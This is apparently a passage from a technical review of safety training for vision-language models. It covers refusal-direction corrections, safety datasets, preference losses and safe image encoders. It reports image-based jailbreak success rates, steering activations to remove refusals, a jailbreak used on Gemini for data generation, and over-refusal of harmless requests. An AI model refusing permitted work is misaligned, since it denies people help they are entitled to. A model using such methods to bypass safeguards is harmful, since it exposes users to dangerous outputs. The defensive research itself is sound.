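Newer models can instead refuse more often when an image is present. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) tested four commercial models and seven open ones. In those with a large effect, refusals of borderline requests rose by 23 to 51 percentage points when an image was attached, even if the instructions said to ignore it. Some models showed no such effect. Gemma-4-31B's over-refusal with ordinary safe images fits the same pattern. This may happen because the part of an activation that comes from the image can point towards refusal whether or not the input is safe (*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, 2026).

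We therefore can't predict from the modality gap alone whether a model will refuse too little or too much. The direction of the shift probably depends on how developers trained the model with images. The shift also doesn't have to cause many harmful answers. Without any correction, Qwen3-VL-8B answered only 2.4% of the HADES requests harmfully in Wei and colleagues' tests.

### What a successful correction shows

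When a correction restores refusals without changing a model's weights, it shows that the model could still refuse, but not necessarily why it had failed to. CMRM, CoCA and a plain safety instruction all restore refusals by different means, so they can't all be reversing the original cause. JRS-Rem's direction comes from comparing refused requests with answered ones, so moving an activation back along it should encourage refusal whatever caused the failure.

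Wei and colleagues ran two checks that strengthen their case. They subtracted an equally large movement in a random direction, and the attack success rate on HADES stayed at 84.2%. They also pushed refused requests along d, which produced harmful answers to 67.7% to 80.1% of them, compared with at most 1.6% for a random direction. So d affects refusal, and the size of the change alone can't explain the result. It is less certain that the image's movement along d causes most ordinary failures.

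Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed a better test of the cause in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*. They took a refusal direction from text requests and estimated the average drift between text requests and versions with images, audio or video. They then removed any part of the drift that lay along the refusal direction, so that subtracting the rest from an activation couldn't directly push it towards refusal at that layer.

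Reducing the drift still restored refusals. In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the activations moved towards refusal in later layers, and much more for harmful requests than for harmless ones. This is the best evidence so far that the drift itself interferes with refusal, since the model's own later processing responded to the harm once the drift was smaller. ReGap, a version that adapts the correction to each request, reduced the success rate of image attacks on this model from 82.1% to 17.1%. On the larger Qwen3-Omni-30B, it reduced the rate only from 83.8% to 48.5%. The drift may be only part of the cause in that model, or the estimate of it may be poor.

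Even this test can't rule out compliance bias. If visual instruction tuning taught the model to answer whenever an image is present, subtracting the traces of the image would also bring refusals back. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that researchers have repeatedly found that what a model represents may not match what it does, and that some directions found by probes have no effect on behaviour. Zou and colleagues' 65% accuracy and Wei and colleagues' near-perfect separation therefore can't establish what makes a model refuse.

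These corrections differ in how much safety labelling they need. *VLM-Guard* uses 64 harmful and 64 harmless questions to find its direction, and JRS-Rem uses 50 refused and 50 answered requests. The per-request version of CMRM needs no labels because it compares each request only with itself. CoCA needs a written rule. All of them rely on safety the model has already learned. LLaVA-1.5-7B had an attack success rate of 49.2% on the text-only version of MM-SafetyBench, and ShiftDC lowered the rate on the image versions to between 38.0% and 43.6%. The image is then no longer the main problem, and the model needs better safety training.

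## What do safety labels and contrastive pairs provide, and what do they cost?

Developers usually teach a model new refusals by fine-tuning it on examples with safety labels. A label may mark a request, image or answer as unsafe, or it may be a target answer that shows the model how to refuse.

Removing harmful examples from the ordinary training data doesn't have the same effect. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) retrained LLaVA-v1.5 without the 247 training examples that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe. The 7-billion-parameter version then complied with 22.5% of the harmful questions in a text test, down from 26.5%. The language model inside it had complied with only 9.5% before visual instruction tuning.

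Zong and colleagues therefore built VLGuard, a set of questions about images with target answers. The later papers *SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) mainly provide preference pairs, which are two answers to the same request with one marked as better. The ContraSafe-VL data set (Wu and colleagues, 2026) has both preference pairs and contrastive pairs. In a contrastive pair, the same question comes with two different images, and only one combination is safe to answer.

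| Data set | Size | Who or what did the labelling | Reported effort or cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VLGuard | 2,000 images with about 3,000 questions and answers | GPT-4V | The price of GPT-4V limited the number of images |
| SPA-VL | 100,788 preference pairs | GPT-4V, or Gemini where GPT-4V refused | People inspected all the images |
| Safe RLHF-V | About 32,000 requests | Apparently GPT-4o | People filtered the images in several rounds |
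| MM-RLHF | 120,000 preference pairs on 29,997 questions | More than 50 annotators and 8 experts | Two months |
| ContraSafe-VL | 53,101 requests, including 10,115 contrastive pairs | Several open models | Nine candidate answers for every request |

### What the labels record

VLGuard's training images come from existing research datasets, including hateful memes and misleading advertisements. For each of the 1,023 harmless images, GPT-4V generated a harmless question with an answer and a harmful question with a refusal. For each of the 977 harmful images, it generated one question and an answer explaining what was wrong with the image.

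A model can therefore do well on VLGuard without combining the picture with the question. It can object whenever the picture is harmful, and otherwise decide whether to refuse from the words alone. This design doesn't teach the model to help a content moderator who asks what a hateful meme means, or to notice when a picture makes an innocent question dangerous.

SPA-VL used Gemini models to write three prompts about each image and collected answers from 12 models. GPT-4V then compared two of the answers for harmlessness and helpfulness, once in each order, and SPA-VL kept the pair only if GPT-4V chose the same answer both times.

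A preference label records only which of two answers was better, and sometimes both were bad, so a preferred answer isn't necessarily safe. A separate safety classifier rated 11.7% of the preferred answers in SPA-VL's training set as unsafe, compared with 42.23% of the rejected ones.

Including some harmful answers in the training pairs also helps. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA on sets of about 10,000 pairs, varying which models supplied the answers. They tested it on harmful text requests that included an instruction to begin by agreeing. The attack success rate was 65.38% when all the answers came from the three safest models and 6.54% when they came from all 12. Using only the five least safe models was little better than using only the safest, with a rate of 60.77%. The model seems to need examples of both what to do and what to avoid, so someone has to produce and keep harmful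 answers.

BeaverTails-V, the data set in *Safe RLHF-V*, records two preferences for each pair of answers, one for safety and one for helpfulness. If an annotator chose between a bare refusal and a useful but slightly risky answer by marking only which was "better", the label wouldn't show whether safety or helpfulness decided the choice. The safety scale runs from −3 to 3. A bare refusal gets 0, and the highest scores go to answers that explain the danger and suggest something safer. *Safe RLHF-V* doesn't clearly identify the labeller, but its instructions are written for an automated judge, and it defends using GPT-4o for this kind of work.

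BeaverTails-V also rates each image as safe or as showing minor, moderate or severe harm. Ji and colleagues added these levels because annotators looked at different parts of an image and disagreed about whether it was safe. The levels still depend on someone's judgement. For example, skateboarding in a public park counts as minor dangerous behaviour, and a nature scene with litter counts as minor environmental damage. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) trains on about 30,000 BeaverTails-V examples and tests on about 590 others.

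MM-RLHF is the only one of the five for which people compared all the answers. They scored each answer for helpfulness, accuracy and ethics, ranked the answers and explained the ranking. If all the answers to a question were bad, they wrote a good one, and if all were good, they added deliberate mistakes to one. The 9,575 long questions about images took more than eight minutes each on average, or nearly 1,300 hours in total.

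Most of that effort had little to do with safety, since only 1,999 of the 29,997 questions are about safety. If these also took eight minutes each, one person could label them in about 270 hours, or roughly seven working weeks. Other hand-labelled sets are smaller. The survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025) lists three with 1,400 to 16,000 examples, all meant to stop models from describing things that aren't in the picture.

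### How ContraSafe-VL makes its pairs

Visual leakage, where the typed words already reveal the harm, affects training data as well as benchmarks. Wu and colleagues had a VLM rate requests from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe) and counted scores of 3 or less as unsafe. Requests from BeaverTails-V averaged 1.96 without their images and 2.17 with them. Requests from ContraSafe-VL's contrastive pairs averaged 3.84 without an image, 4.26 with the safe image and 2.51 with the dangerous one.

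BeaverTails-V's images still affect a model's answers. In a test by Ji and colleagues, Qwen2-VL-7B gave harmful answers to 3.6% of the dataset's requests in text alone and to 27.6% with the images. The images made the model more willing to answer requests that were already harmful. ContraSafe-VL is instead meant to teach a model when an image makes an acceptable question harmful.

One of its printed examples asks how to set up some attachments to shoot a group of people from a long distance. Next to a camera and its lenses, this is a question about photography. Next to a rifle and its sights, it could be a request for help with a mass shooting. The team produced such pairs as follows:

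1. They collected images from SPA-VL, BeaverTails-V and two general collections, using search words for 12 categories of risk.
2. People wrote some example requests by hand. A large open model, Qwen3-VL-235B, received ten of these and five images at a time, chose suitable images and wrote new questions. It then discarded questions that were clearly risky without an image.
3. Qwen3-VL-235B wrote an instruction for changing each picture, and an image-editing model carried it out. Some edits replaced something dangerous with something harmless, and others did the reverse. The question stayed exactly the same.
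4. Three models voted on whether each version of the request was safe. The team kept a pair only if the majority found one version safe and the other unsafe.

Edited images can contain small flaws. If only the dangerous images were edited, a model could learn to refuse whenever it detected those flaws. Editing in both directions means that both safe and dangerous images can contain them, so they don't indicate whether to refuse.

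The contrastive pairs make up 20,230 of the 53,101 requests. The other 32,871 cover more situations and kinds of question. The coverage is uneven, with 9,791 unsafe requests about violence but only 103 about plagiarism and intellectual property.

Nine models then answered every request, which makes about 478,000 candidate answers. Qwen3.5-397B compared some of them, and the team used its verdicts to train two smaller scoring models, one for harmlessness (h) and one for helpfulness (u). After putting both scores on a common scale, they combined them:

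S = λh + (1 − λ)u

Suppose λ is 0.8, the value used for two of the three models in the experiments. A careful answer with h = 1.0 and u = −0.5 scores 0.70, while a riskier but much more useful one with h = 0.2 and u = 1.5 scores 0.46. The answer with the highest score becomes the preferred one, and the rejected answer is picked at random from the other eight, so it may be nearly as good as the preferred one.

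### Two answers, or two images

The usual way to train on preference pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts with a frozen copy of the model, called the reference. For an answer y to a question q with an image m, let

r(y; m, q) = log π(y | m, q) − log π_ref(y | m, q)

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and π_ref is the probability from the reference. A positive r means that training has made the answer more likely, and a negative r means less likely. DPO then compares the preferred answer, y⁺, with the rejected one, y⁻, for the same image:

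L_DPO = −log σ(β[r(y⁺; m, q) − r(y⁻; m, q)])

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

Conditional preference optimization (CoPO) keeps the answer and changes the image. It compares an answer's r with the image it suits, m, and with the other image in the contrastive pair, m′:

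L_CoPO = −log σ(β[r(y; m, q) − r(y; m′, q)])

The rifle and camera example shows why this could help. Before training, every r is 0, so both losses are −log σ(0), or about 0.69. Suppose that after some training, r is 4 for a refusal with the rifle image and −6 for shooting instructions with the same image. The difference is 10, so with β = 0.1 the DPO loss falls to −log σ(0.1 × 10), or about 0.31.

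The model may have reached this point by refusing the question whatever the image shows. In that case, r for the refusal is also 4 with the camera image, so the difference between the two images is 0 and the CoPO loss is still 0.69. The loss falls to 0.31 only if the refusal becomes much less likely with the camera image, with r at −6. CoPO also uses the pair in reverse, to make photography advice more likely with the camera image than with the rifle image.

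DPO also trains on the camera request, because ContraSafe-VL includes a preferred and a rejected answer for it. CoPO adds a direct comparison between the two situations. Wu and colleagues sum the two losses with equal weight.

To test how much the image pairs contribute, they trained one version of Qwen2-VL-7B on ordinary preferences alone, without the pairs or CoPO. Two other versions kept CoPO but replaced the contrasting image with a random piece covering 20% or 50% of the original image. A piece of the camera photograph may still show a camera, so the right answer may not change. The full method balanced safety and over-refusal better than all three, especially at high levels of safety.

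This supports the use of carefully edited pairs, but only for one model. Wu and colleagues present the comparison as a plot and don't give the size of the advantage. The version without pairs changed both the data and the loss, so it can't separate the effect of the images from that of CoPO. The cropped versions are more informative because they kept the same loss.

### What the labels buy

A small amount of labelled data can have a large effect on a model with little safety training. Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-v1.5-7B on VLGuard and 5,000 of the model's original training examples. The attack success rate on FigStep fell from 90.4% to 0%, and the share of harmful questions the model answered about VLGuard's harmless test images fell from 87.46% to 0.9%. The training took less than an hour on two A100 GPUs.

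The same team also tried text-only safety examples in place of VLGuard. These barely helped on FigStep, where the attack success rate was still 87%. Hu and colleagues had got good results from text-only training on FigStep's questions, perhaps because the harm was visible in their text. Labels on images seem most useful when the typed words don't reveal the harm.

The 5,000 ordinary examples limited the over-refusal that Wang and colleagues found after training on VLGuard alone. In a text test of harmless questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, LLaVA answered 80.8% with these examples in the training data and 41.6% without them. The choice of ordinary examples may also matter. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) applied the same method to InternVL2-8B, which became overdefensive and noticeably less helpful. LLaVA stayed helpful, which the paper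 attributes to the ordinary examples matching LLaVA's original training data.

More labels help up to a point. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on different amounts of ContraSafe-VL's preference data and measured safety on eight test sets and over-refusal on two:

| Preference examples | Average safety score | Average over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 87.90% | 4.06% |
| 5,000 | 91.35% | 5.01% |
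| 10,000 | 93.21% | 7.02% |
| 20,000 | 95.85% | 8.86% |
| 30,000 | 96.73% | 8.46% |
| 50,000 | 96.40% | 7.21% |
| 53,101 (all) | 96.89% | 6.26% |

The first 20,000 examples produced nearly nine tenths of the safety gain. The rest of the data mainly lowered over-refusal, from 89 to 63 per 1,000 harmless requests, still above the 41 at the top of the table. Anyone who looks only at the safety score could stop at 20,000 examples and end up with the model that refuses harmless requests most often.

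Before training the model on the 1,000 preference examples in the top row, Wu and colleagues had already fine-tuned it on labeled data, the preferred answers to 20,000 ContraSafe-VL requests. That fine-tuning raised its average safety score from 71.49% to 87.14%. The first 1,000 preference examples added less than a point, and the fine-tuning improved safety more than all the preference training that followed.

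SPA-VL shows a similar levelling off. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO and tested it on MM-SafetyBench. The average attack success rate fell from 20.54% before training to 18.75% with 1,000 pairs, 4.46% with 5,000 and 0.60% with 30,000. It rose slightly to 1.49% with 90,000, probably because of a handful of answers.

Wu and colleagues also compared data sets. They gave three models the same initial fine-tuning, and then trained each one on preferences from a single source:

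| Average safety score | Qwen2-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As released | 71.49% | 80.84% | 92.03% |
| After the initial fine-tuning | 87.14% | 88.98% | 90.52% |
| Then MM-RLHF | 95.46% | 93.94% | 93.03% |
| Then SPA-VL | 93.77% | 94.58% | 95.27% |
| Then Safe RLHF-V | 93.71% | 96.14% | 94.77% |
| Then ContraSafe-VL | 96.89% | 96.93% | 96.35% |

ContraSafe-VL had the highest safety score for every model, but it beat the next-best set by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. SingGuard-8B, the classifier that scored these answers, was also one of the three judges that voted on ContraSafe-VL's labels, so some of the lead may reflect a closer match with this classifier's criteria for harm. A more convincing advantage is that ContraSafe-VL generally achieved its safety scores with less over-refusal than the other sets.

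Labels help a newer model less. Qwen3-VL-8B gained about four points overall, and the initial fine-tuning made it slightly worse. Its largest gain was on JailBreakV, where ContraSafe-VL raised the share of harmless answers from 60% to 79.64% and SPA-VL raised it to 84.29%. Contrasting images may help little there, since the problem is probably the wording. Qwen3-VL's average on three benchmarks of general ability fell slightly, from 66.27 to 65.72.

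### When the model learns the wrong cue

*Safety Mirage* (Chen et al., 2025) argues that fine-tuning on labelled examples often teaches a model surface cues rather than how to recognise harm. The model associates refusal with certain words or phrasings that are common in the harmful examples, which can be enough for it to refuse the right test questions. But changing a single word can get a harmful request past the model or make it refuse a harmless one.

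Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *SAFECOT* how badly this can go. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B-Vision on about 2,000 harmful requests, mostly from MM-SafetyBench, paired with stock refusals, and an equal number of ordinary requests from another collection. On held-out examples from the same sources, the model looked almost perfect, refusing all the harmful requests and accepting 98.37% of the ordinary ones.

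They then tested the model on 300 questions from Multimodal Situational Safety, each with a safe and a dangerous picture. The model refused nearly everything. It had probably learned to tell the two training collections apart, and the new questions looked more like the harmful collection. The flawed pictures in MM-SafetyBench may have added to the problem, since pairing a harmless picture with a refusal teaches the model to refuse harmless inputs.

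Ma and colleagues' method, SafeCoT, adds a short reason before each refusal. In the simplest version, the reason is a fixed sentence naming the risk category, such as violence, that the data set already records. In another version, a moderately sized VLM writes a reason specific to the image, request and category it receives.

| Training of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | Refused with the dangerous picture | Answered with the safe picture |
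| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12.3% | 98.7% |
| Stock refusals, 2,030 harmful examples | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| Fixed reasons, 2,030 harmful examples | 51.7% | 67.0% |
| Written reasons, 2,030 harmful examples | 66.3% | 74.5% |
| Fixed reasons, 100 harmful examples | 46.2% | 91.2% |

The model trained on only 100 harmful examples was right 68.7% of the time overall, compared with 59.4% for the model trained on 2,030 examples with the same kind of reasons. Ma and colleagues suggest from this that a little supervision may be enough. But the higher score came from fewer needless refusals, and the model still answered more than half of the dangerous requests. Using fewer examples of any kind might have reduced needless refusals simply by changing the model less.

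The scoring is also uncertain. These percentages come from a language-model judge, but when the team counted stock refusal phrases instead, the version with written reasons refused only 35.0% of the dangerous requests, about half the rate in the table. SafeCoT makes better use of existing labels, but someone still has to decide which requests are harmful and which category they belong to.

Contrastive pairs address the problem of wording more directly, since the same words get opposite answers depending on the image. But a model could still rely on a cue in the image. If every rifle in the training data came with a refusal, the model could learn to refuse all questions about rifles, including a museum visitor's question about how old one is. Preventing this requires training on different questions about the same dangerous image, some of them harmless. ContraSafe-VL's additional requests may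 help with this.

### Which costs remain?

Human labour is a weaker objection to safety labels than it was in 2024. GPT-4V's price limited VLGuard to 2,000 images, while two years later Wu and colleagues used open models to label more than 53,000 requests. Anyone training a small model can also download existing datasets. But people still do some of the work, and using models for the rest creates some new problems.

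Commercial models can refuse to label harmful material. GPT-4V refused to compare some of SPA-VL's answers, and Gemini wrote harder questions only after the team used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. Wu and colleagues chose open models to avoid such refusals. Their method still needs a lot of compute, because nine models answer every request and some of the judges are very large.

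Automatic labels can also be wrong in ways that more data won't fix. Ji and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 Vision, a ready-made classifier, wrongly flagged 71% of the safe examples in BeaverTails-V, compared with 20% for their own classifier, which was trained on the dataset's severity levels. If a developer used the ready-made classifier to choose which requests a model is trained to refuse, the model would probably learn to refuse many safe ones.

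Evidence conflicts on how well a strong model can replace a human annotator. GPT-4V agreed with humans on 94% to 98% of a sample of SPA-VL pairs, depending on the kind of question. In MM-RLHF, Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4o did much worse than human experts at comparing answers. This may be because SPA-VL deliberately paired answers from models with different safety records, so the better answer was often obvious, while MM-RLHF's annotators had to notice small errors in good answers. Models can probably handle the easy safety labels, which leaves people with the borderline cases.

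People also still look at the images. *SPA-VL* describes its construction as fully automated, yet people inspected every picture to remove explicit material. The people who filtered BeaverTails-V's images worked with categories that include gore, animal abuse and self-harm. The papers describe this checking as quality control and don't measure its effect on the people who did it, so there is no figure for that effect as there is for hours and processor time. A model could screen out the worst images first, but someone would have to check for its mistakes.

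Some images can't legally be collected. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in most countries, and a research purpose doesn't generally make it legal. BeaverTails-V's list of harms includes sexual crimes against minors, but a developer can't collect real examples the way it could collect photographs of weapons. More annotators or a cheaper judge wouldn't help with this kind of harm, and training has to rely on text, harmless substitutes or what the model learns from other categories.

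There is some evidence that a model can learn to refuse one category of harmful image from examples of others. Zong and colleagues removed all the privacy examples from a 500-image sample of VLGuard, and LLaVA trained on the rest still refused every harmful privacy image in the test. But VLGuard's harmful images always call for an objection, so we can't tell whether the model recognised privacy violations or had only learned to object to images that looked suspicious.

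## Can labels on concepts replace labels on answers?

The labels in VLGuard and ContraSafe-VL apply to particular requests and answers, so a new kind of question needs new examples. A label on a concept records what a picture shows, such as a weapon or a forged document. If a model learned to recognise these things, it could use that knowledge for any question about them, and nobody would have to write or rank answers. This assumes that a model behaves well once it recognises a danger. Wei and colleagues found that LLaVA often answers requests whose harm it seems to recognise, so the assumption needs testing.

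### PSA-VLM

A concept bottleneck is a layer in which a model predicts concepts that people have chosen, then bases its output on those predictions. For example, a model that grades knee X-rays might first predict whether there is a bone spur. A doctor who disagrees can correct that prediction, and the grade changes with it.

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *PSA-VLM*, built a version of this for LLaVA-v1.5. The method is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows clearly how concept labels can affect an answer. It adds three parts to the model:

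1. The safety projector is a second connector. It takes the same image features as the ordinary one and converts them into features meant to capture risk.
2. The safety tokens are two sets of 64 trainable vectors. One set joins the ordinary image features and the other joins the safety features. They help signal that an image is unsafe, but nobody can read off what each vector stands for.
3. The safety head combines the safety features with the user's text and predicts a type and a level of risk. There are six types (politics, illegal content, insults and bullying, fairness, privacy, and misleading content) and three levels.

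The software uses the head's prediction to choose a prewritten warning, then adds it to the user's request. For a possible privacy risk, the warning says that the image may contain personal information and instructs the model to answer cautiously. At the highest level, the warning also allows the model to refuse.

The language model still receives the ordinary image features, which it needs to describe the picture, so information can reach the answer without passing through the named concepts.

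Training has two stages. In the first, Liu and colleagues froze the original model and trained only the new parts, using about 11,000 risky images with text and 3,000 harmless ones. People had sorted the risky images by type and level. This took about an hour on four GPUs. The loss has three terms:

L = L_type + L_level + L_LLM

The first two terms penalise the head for giving a low probability to the correct type or level. The third trains the model to produce a target text, so this method still uses labels on answers. In the second stage, the team fine-tuned the language model on about 100,000 examples, most of them harmless, which took eight hours on eight GPUs.

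GPT-4 models scored the answers out of 10, with higher scores for safer answers. RTVLM is a general set of test attacks, and the other rows use collections of risky images:

| Safety score | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | After VLGuard training (LoRA) | PSA-VLM, stage one | PSA-VLM, stage two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTVLM | 6.39 | 8.09 | 8.18 | 8.26 |
| Harmful politics | 7.00 | 7.58 | 9.00 | 8.91 |
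| Pornography | 1.19 | 6.83 | 7.49 | 6.82 |
| Cyberbullying | 5.67 | 7.33 | 6.43 | 7.20 |

Most of the gain came from the first stage, which takes little compute. Political images are the only category where PSA-VLM clearly beats VLGuard training, and the comparison favours PSA-VLM because Liu and colleagues trained it on 80% of RTVLM and tested it on the remaining 20%.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the safety head. The score on pornographic images was 1.51 with neither the head nor the tokens, 1.61 with only the tokens, and 7.64 with only the head. Since the head works by choosing a warning, the gain may have come more from reminding LLaVA about safety than from improving its understanding of risk. A plain safety instruction had a similar effect on VLSBench, though the head can limit the warning to images that seem to need it. In an earlier version of the work, Liu and colleagues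 reported that the head predicted the risk level correctly for 96% of test images on average, and the risk type for 94%.

Developers can change how the model handles one kind of risk without retraining it. Liu and colleagues turned off the defence against pornography while leaving the others on, and also switched the model's ability to read CAPTCHAs on and off. A developer could use this to apply different rules to adults and children. But pornography and CAPTCHAs both belong to the "illegal content" type, so controlling them separately requires finer categories than the six types.

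The head also raised false alarms. On MME, a general test of visual ability, it classified pictures of computer code and arithmetic as jailbreaks, film posters as deceptive advertising, and artworks with nudity as pornography. It treated celebrities as privacy risks, even when the question was only whether an actor was Hugh Jackman. The model scored 23.2 out of 200 on the celebrity questions and 144.1 after the team adjusted the filter. Because the team adjusted it after finding the problem on MME, the higher score is weak evidence about false alarms on other harmless pictures.

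### Moving dangerous concepts inside the encoder

Another approach changes the image encoder so that the language model receives less harmful content. It builds on CLIP, a pair of encoders for images and text. CLIP's training gives a photograph and its caption similar vectors, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder, so a developer can replace that encoder with a modified version without changing the rest of the model.

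Safe-CLIP introduced this method in 2024. Its training data come in groups of four: an ordinary photograph, its caption, a rewritten caption that adds something dangerous, and a generated image of the rewritten caption. Training moves the vectors of the dangerous image and caption towards those of the safe ones. For a dangerous image v\* and its safe caption t, one of the losses is

L = −log [exp(cos(V(v\*), T₀(t))/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(V(v\*), T₀(tⱼ))/τ)]

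Here V is the image encoder being trained, T₀ is a frozen copy of the text encoder, and τ is a constant. The sum covers all safe captions in the current batch. Training lowers the loss by moving the image closer to its assigned caption and further from the others. Additional losses keep safe images and captions near their original positions.

Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) argue in *SafeR-CLIP* that the assigned caption is often a poor match. In one case, a caption about a gun on a table next to a child was paired with a safe one about a cake on a table next to fruit. A caption about a child sitting at a table with food would have been much closer, but if that caption appears in the same batch, Safe-CLIP's loss pushes the image away from it.

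Safe-CLIP damages CLIP's ability to recognise ordinary things. Researchers measure that ability with zero-shot accuracy, the share of pictures that CLIP matches to the correct category name without training for the task. In Yousaf and colleagues' tests on 11 data sets, Safe-CLIP reduced average accuracy from 74.3% to 52.2%.

SafeR-CLIP first finds the safe caption in the training data that is closest to each dangerous one, and uses it as the new target, t̂. It then compares the image with only two captions, the target and the dangerous caption t\*:

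L = log(1 + exp[cos(V(v\*), T₀(t\*)) − cos(V(v\*), T₀(t̂))])

Suppose the image of the gun has a similarity of 0.30 to its dangerous caption and 0.20 to the caption about the child with food. The loss is log(1 + e^0.1), or about 0.74. If training changes the similarities to 0.10 and 0.30, the loss falls to about 0.60. Other safe captions don't enter the calculation, so the loss doesn't push the image away from them. Training starts with pairs whose captions are similar and adds harder pairs later.

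SafeR-CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was 60.2%, 8 percentage points above Safe-CLIP's but still 14 below the original CLIP's. About half of that loss may have little to do with moving dangerous concepts, because CLIP also dropped to 67.3% when fine-tuned on the safe examples alone.

### Separate labels for text and image

Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP treat every generated caption and image as dangerous. But an image generated from a caption about fraud can show an ordinary office, and moving that image's vector distorts how the encoder represents something harmless. *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels the caption and the image separately.

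They started from 578 concepts, such as "terrorist" and "knives", and grouped them into 28 categories. For each of 195,000 photographs, a language model rewrote the caption around one of the concepts, and an image generator drew the result. The language model then judged whether the new caption was safe. Two image classifiers checked the picture, which counted as unsafe if either flagged it. Nearly half of the generated pairs had at least one safe part:

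| Generated caption | Generated image | Share of pairs | What training does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.3% | Moves both towards the original caption and photograph, and keeps them matched to each other |
| Unsafe | Safe | 30.5% | Moves only the caption |
| Safe | Unsafe | 8.4% | Moves only the image |
| Safe | Safe | 8.8% | Keeps both where CLIP had put them |

The label on a generated image v̄ decides which of two losses applies:

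L_keep = −cos(V(v̄), V₀(v̄))

L_move = −cos(V(v̄), V₀(v))

V₀ is a frozen copy of the original image encoder, and v is the original photograph. The loss keeps a safe image close to its old vector and moves an unsafe image towards the photograph's vector. Captions have corresponding losses. The full objective also preserves the real photographs and captions, pulls the unsafe half of a mixed pair towards the safe half, and keeps two unsafe halves matched.

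The clearest evidence for separate labels comes from image generation. Poppi and colleagues used their text encoder in the image generator Stable Diffusion and gave it prompts from a collection of risky requests. Classifiers judged 3.5% of the resulting images harmful, compared with 6.7% when the team trained the encoder as if all generated material were unsafe.

The labels contain a fair number of errors. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, people agreed with the automatic label for 86% of the captions and 81% of the images. ShieldCLIP still preserved more of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy than the earlier methods did. Averaged over the six data sets that Poppi and colleagues used, accuracy was about 80% for CLIP, 79% for ShieldCLIP, 77% for SafeR-CLIP and 73% for Safe-CLIP.

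### What happens when LLaVA uses these encoders

Both teams put their encoders into LLaVA and had it describe real unsafe images. NudeNet and the collection of web links contain mostly sexual images, while SMID covers a wider range of harm.

| Share of descriptions judged harmful | Original CLIP | Safe-CLIP | SafeR-CLIP | ShieldCLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NudeNet, SafeR-CLIP team | 75.5% | 31.5% | 25.4% | not tested |
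| NudeNet, ShieldCLIP team | 58.6% | 14.6% | 17.4% | 12.5% |
| Web links, SafeR-CLIP team | 56.4% | 27.9% | 27.6% | not tested |
| Web links, ShieldCLIP team | 32.4% | 7.5% | 10.2% | 6.2% |
| SMID, SafeR-CLIP team | 24.2% | 8.8% | 7.7% | not tested |
| SMID, ShieldCLIP team | 8.8% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 2.5% |

All three encoders greatly reduced harmful descriptions, but it is less clear which is best. SafeR-CLIP did better than Safe-CLIP on all three collections in the SafeR-CLIP paper's tests, and worse on two of them in the ShieldCLIP paper's tests. The ShieldCLIP tests used 1,000 images from each collection, so the small differences between ShieldCLIP and Safe-CLIP may be due to chance.

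A harmless description can also be false. One test image shows a sink full of red liquid. With the original encoder, LLaVA described what appeared to be blood and suggested that someone had been injured. With ShieldCLIP, it described a sink filled with water and a black spoon floating on top. The second description counts as safe, but it would be useless to a user who needed help with an injury. The modified encoder had kept the signs of danger from reaching the language model, so the model couldn't warn about them.

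This is a serious limitation for requests like those in SIUO, where a good answer depends on noticing a danger. The LLaVA tests also measured only image descriptions, so they don't show how often the model would help with a harmful request.

### Reading concepts from activations

A concept dictionary is a list of directions in a model's activations, each meant to represent one concept. *SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses one with models that control robots. These models take a camera image and an instruction and produce an action, so a harmful output can injure someone directly.

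The team builds the dictionary before the robot is in use:

1. A vision-language model lists the objects and other entities in a set of robot tasks, such as a bowl, a knife or gasoline.
2. A language model writes ordinary instructions involving each concept, and gives the concept a harm score, w, between 0 and 1.
3. The robot's model processes these instructions with images, and the team records its activations in the last layer.
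4. For each concept, the team finds the direction in which its activations vary most, a method called principal component analysis.

The last step may not isolate the concept. The standard form of this analysis first subtracts the average, which removes much of what the gasoline instructions have in common. The direction it then finds could reflect a difference between the instructions, such as whether the robot is pouring the gasoline or carrying it.

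When the robot receives a new instruction, the software approximates its activation as a mixture of a few dictionary directions. The coefficient zᵢ is the amount of concept i in the mixture. The total risk is

s = Σ wᵢ|zᵢ|

If s is above a threshold, the software shrinks the coefficients that contribute most to the risk and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Suppose gasoline has w = 0.9 and z = 0.5, and a stove has w = 0.3 and z = 0.4. The total is 0.45 + 0.12 = 0.57. With a threshold of 0.5, the software might reduce z for gasoline to 0.1, which lowers the total to 0.21. The robot can then continue with a weakened signal for gasoline.

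Wen and colleagues report that this reduced attack success rates by more than 70% while the robots kept their ability to do ordinary tasks. The robot's model needs no retraining.

### Which labels remain?

| Method | Remaining labels on concepts or content | Labels on answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PSA-VLM | Risk type and level for about 11,000 images, sorted by people | Target texts, plus handwritten warnings |
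| Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP | Pairs of safe and unsafe images and captions | None |
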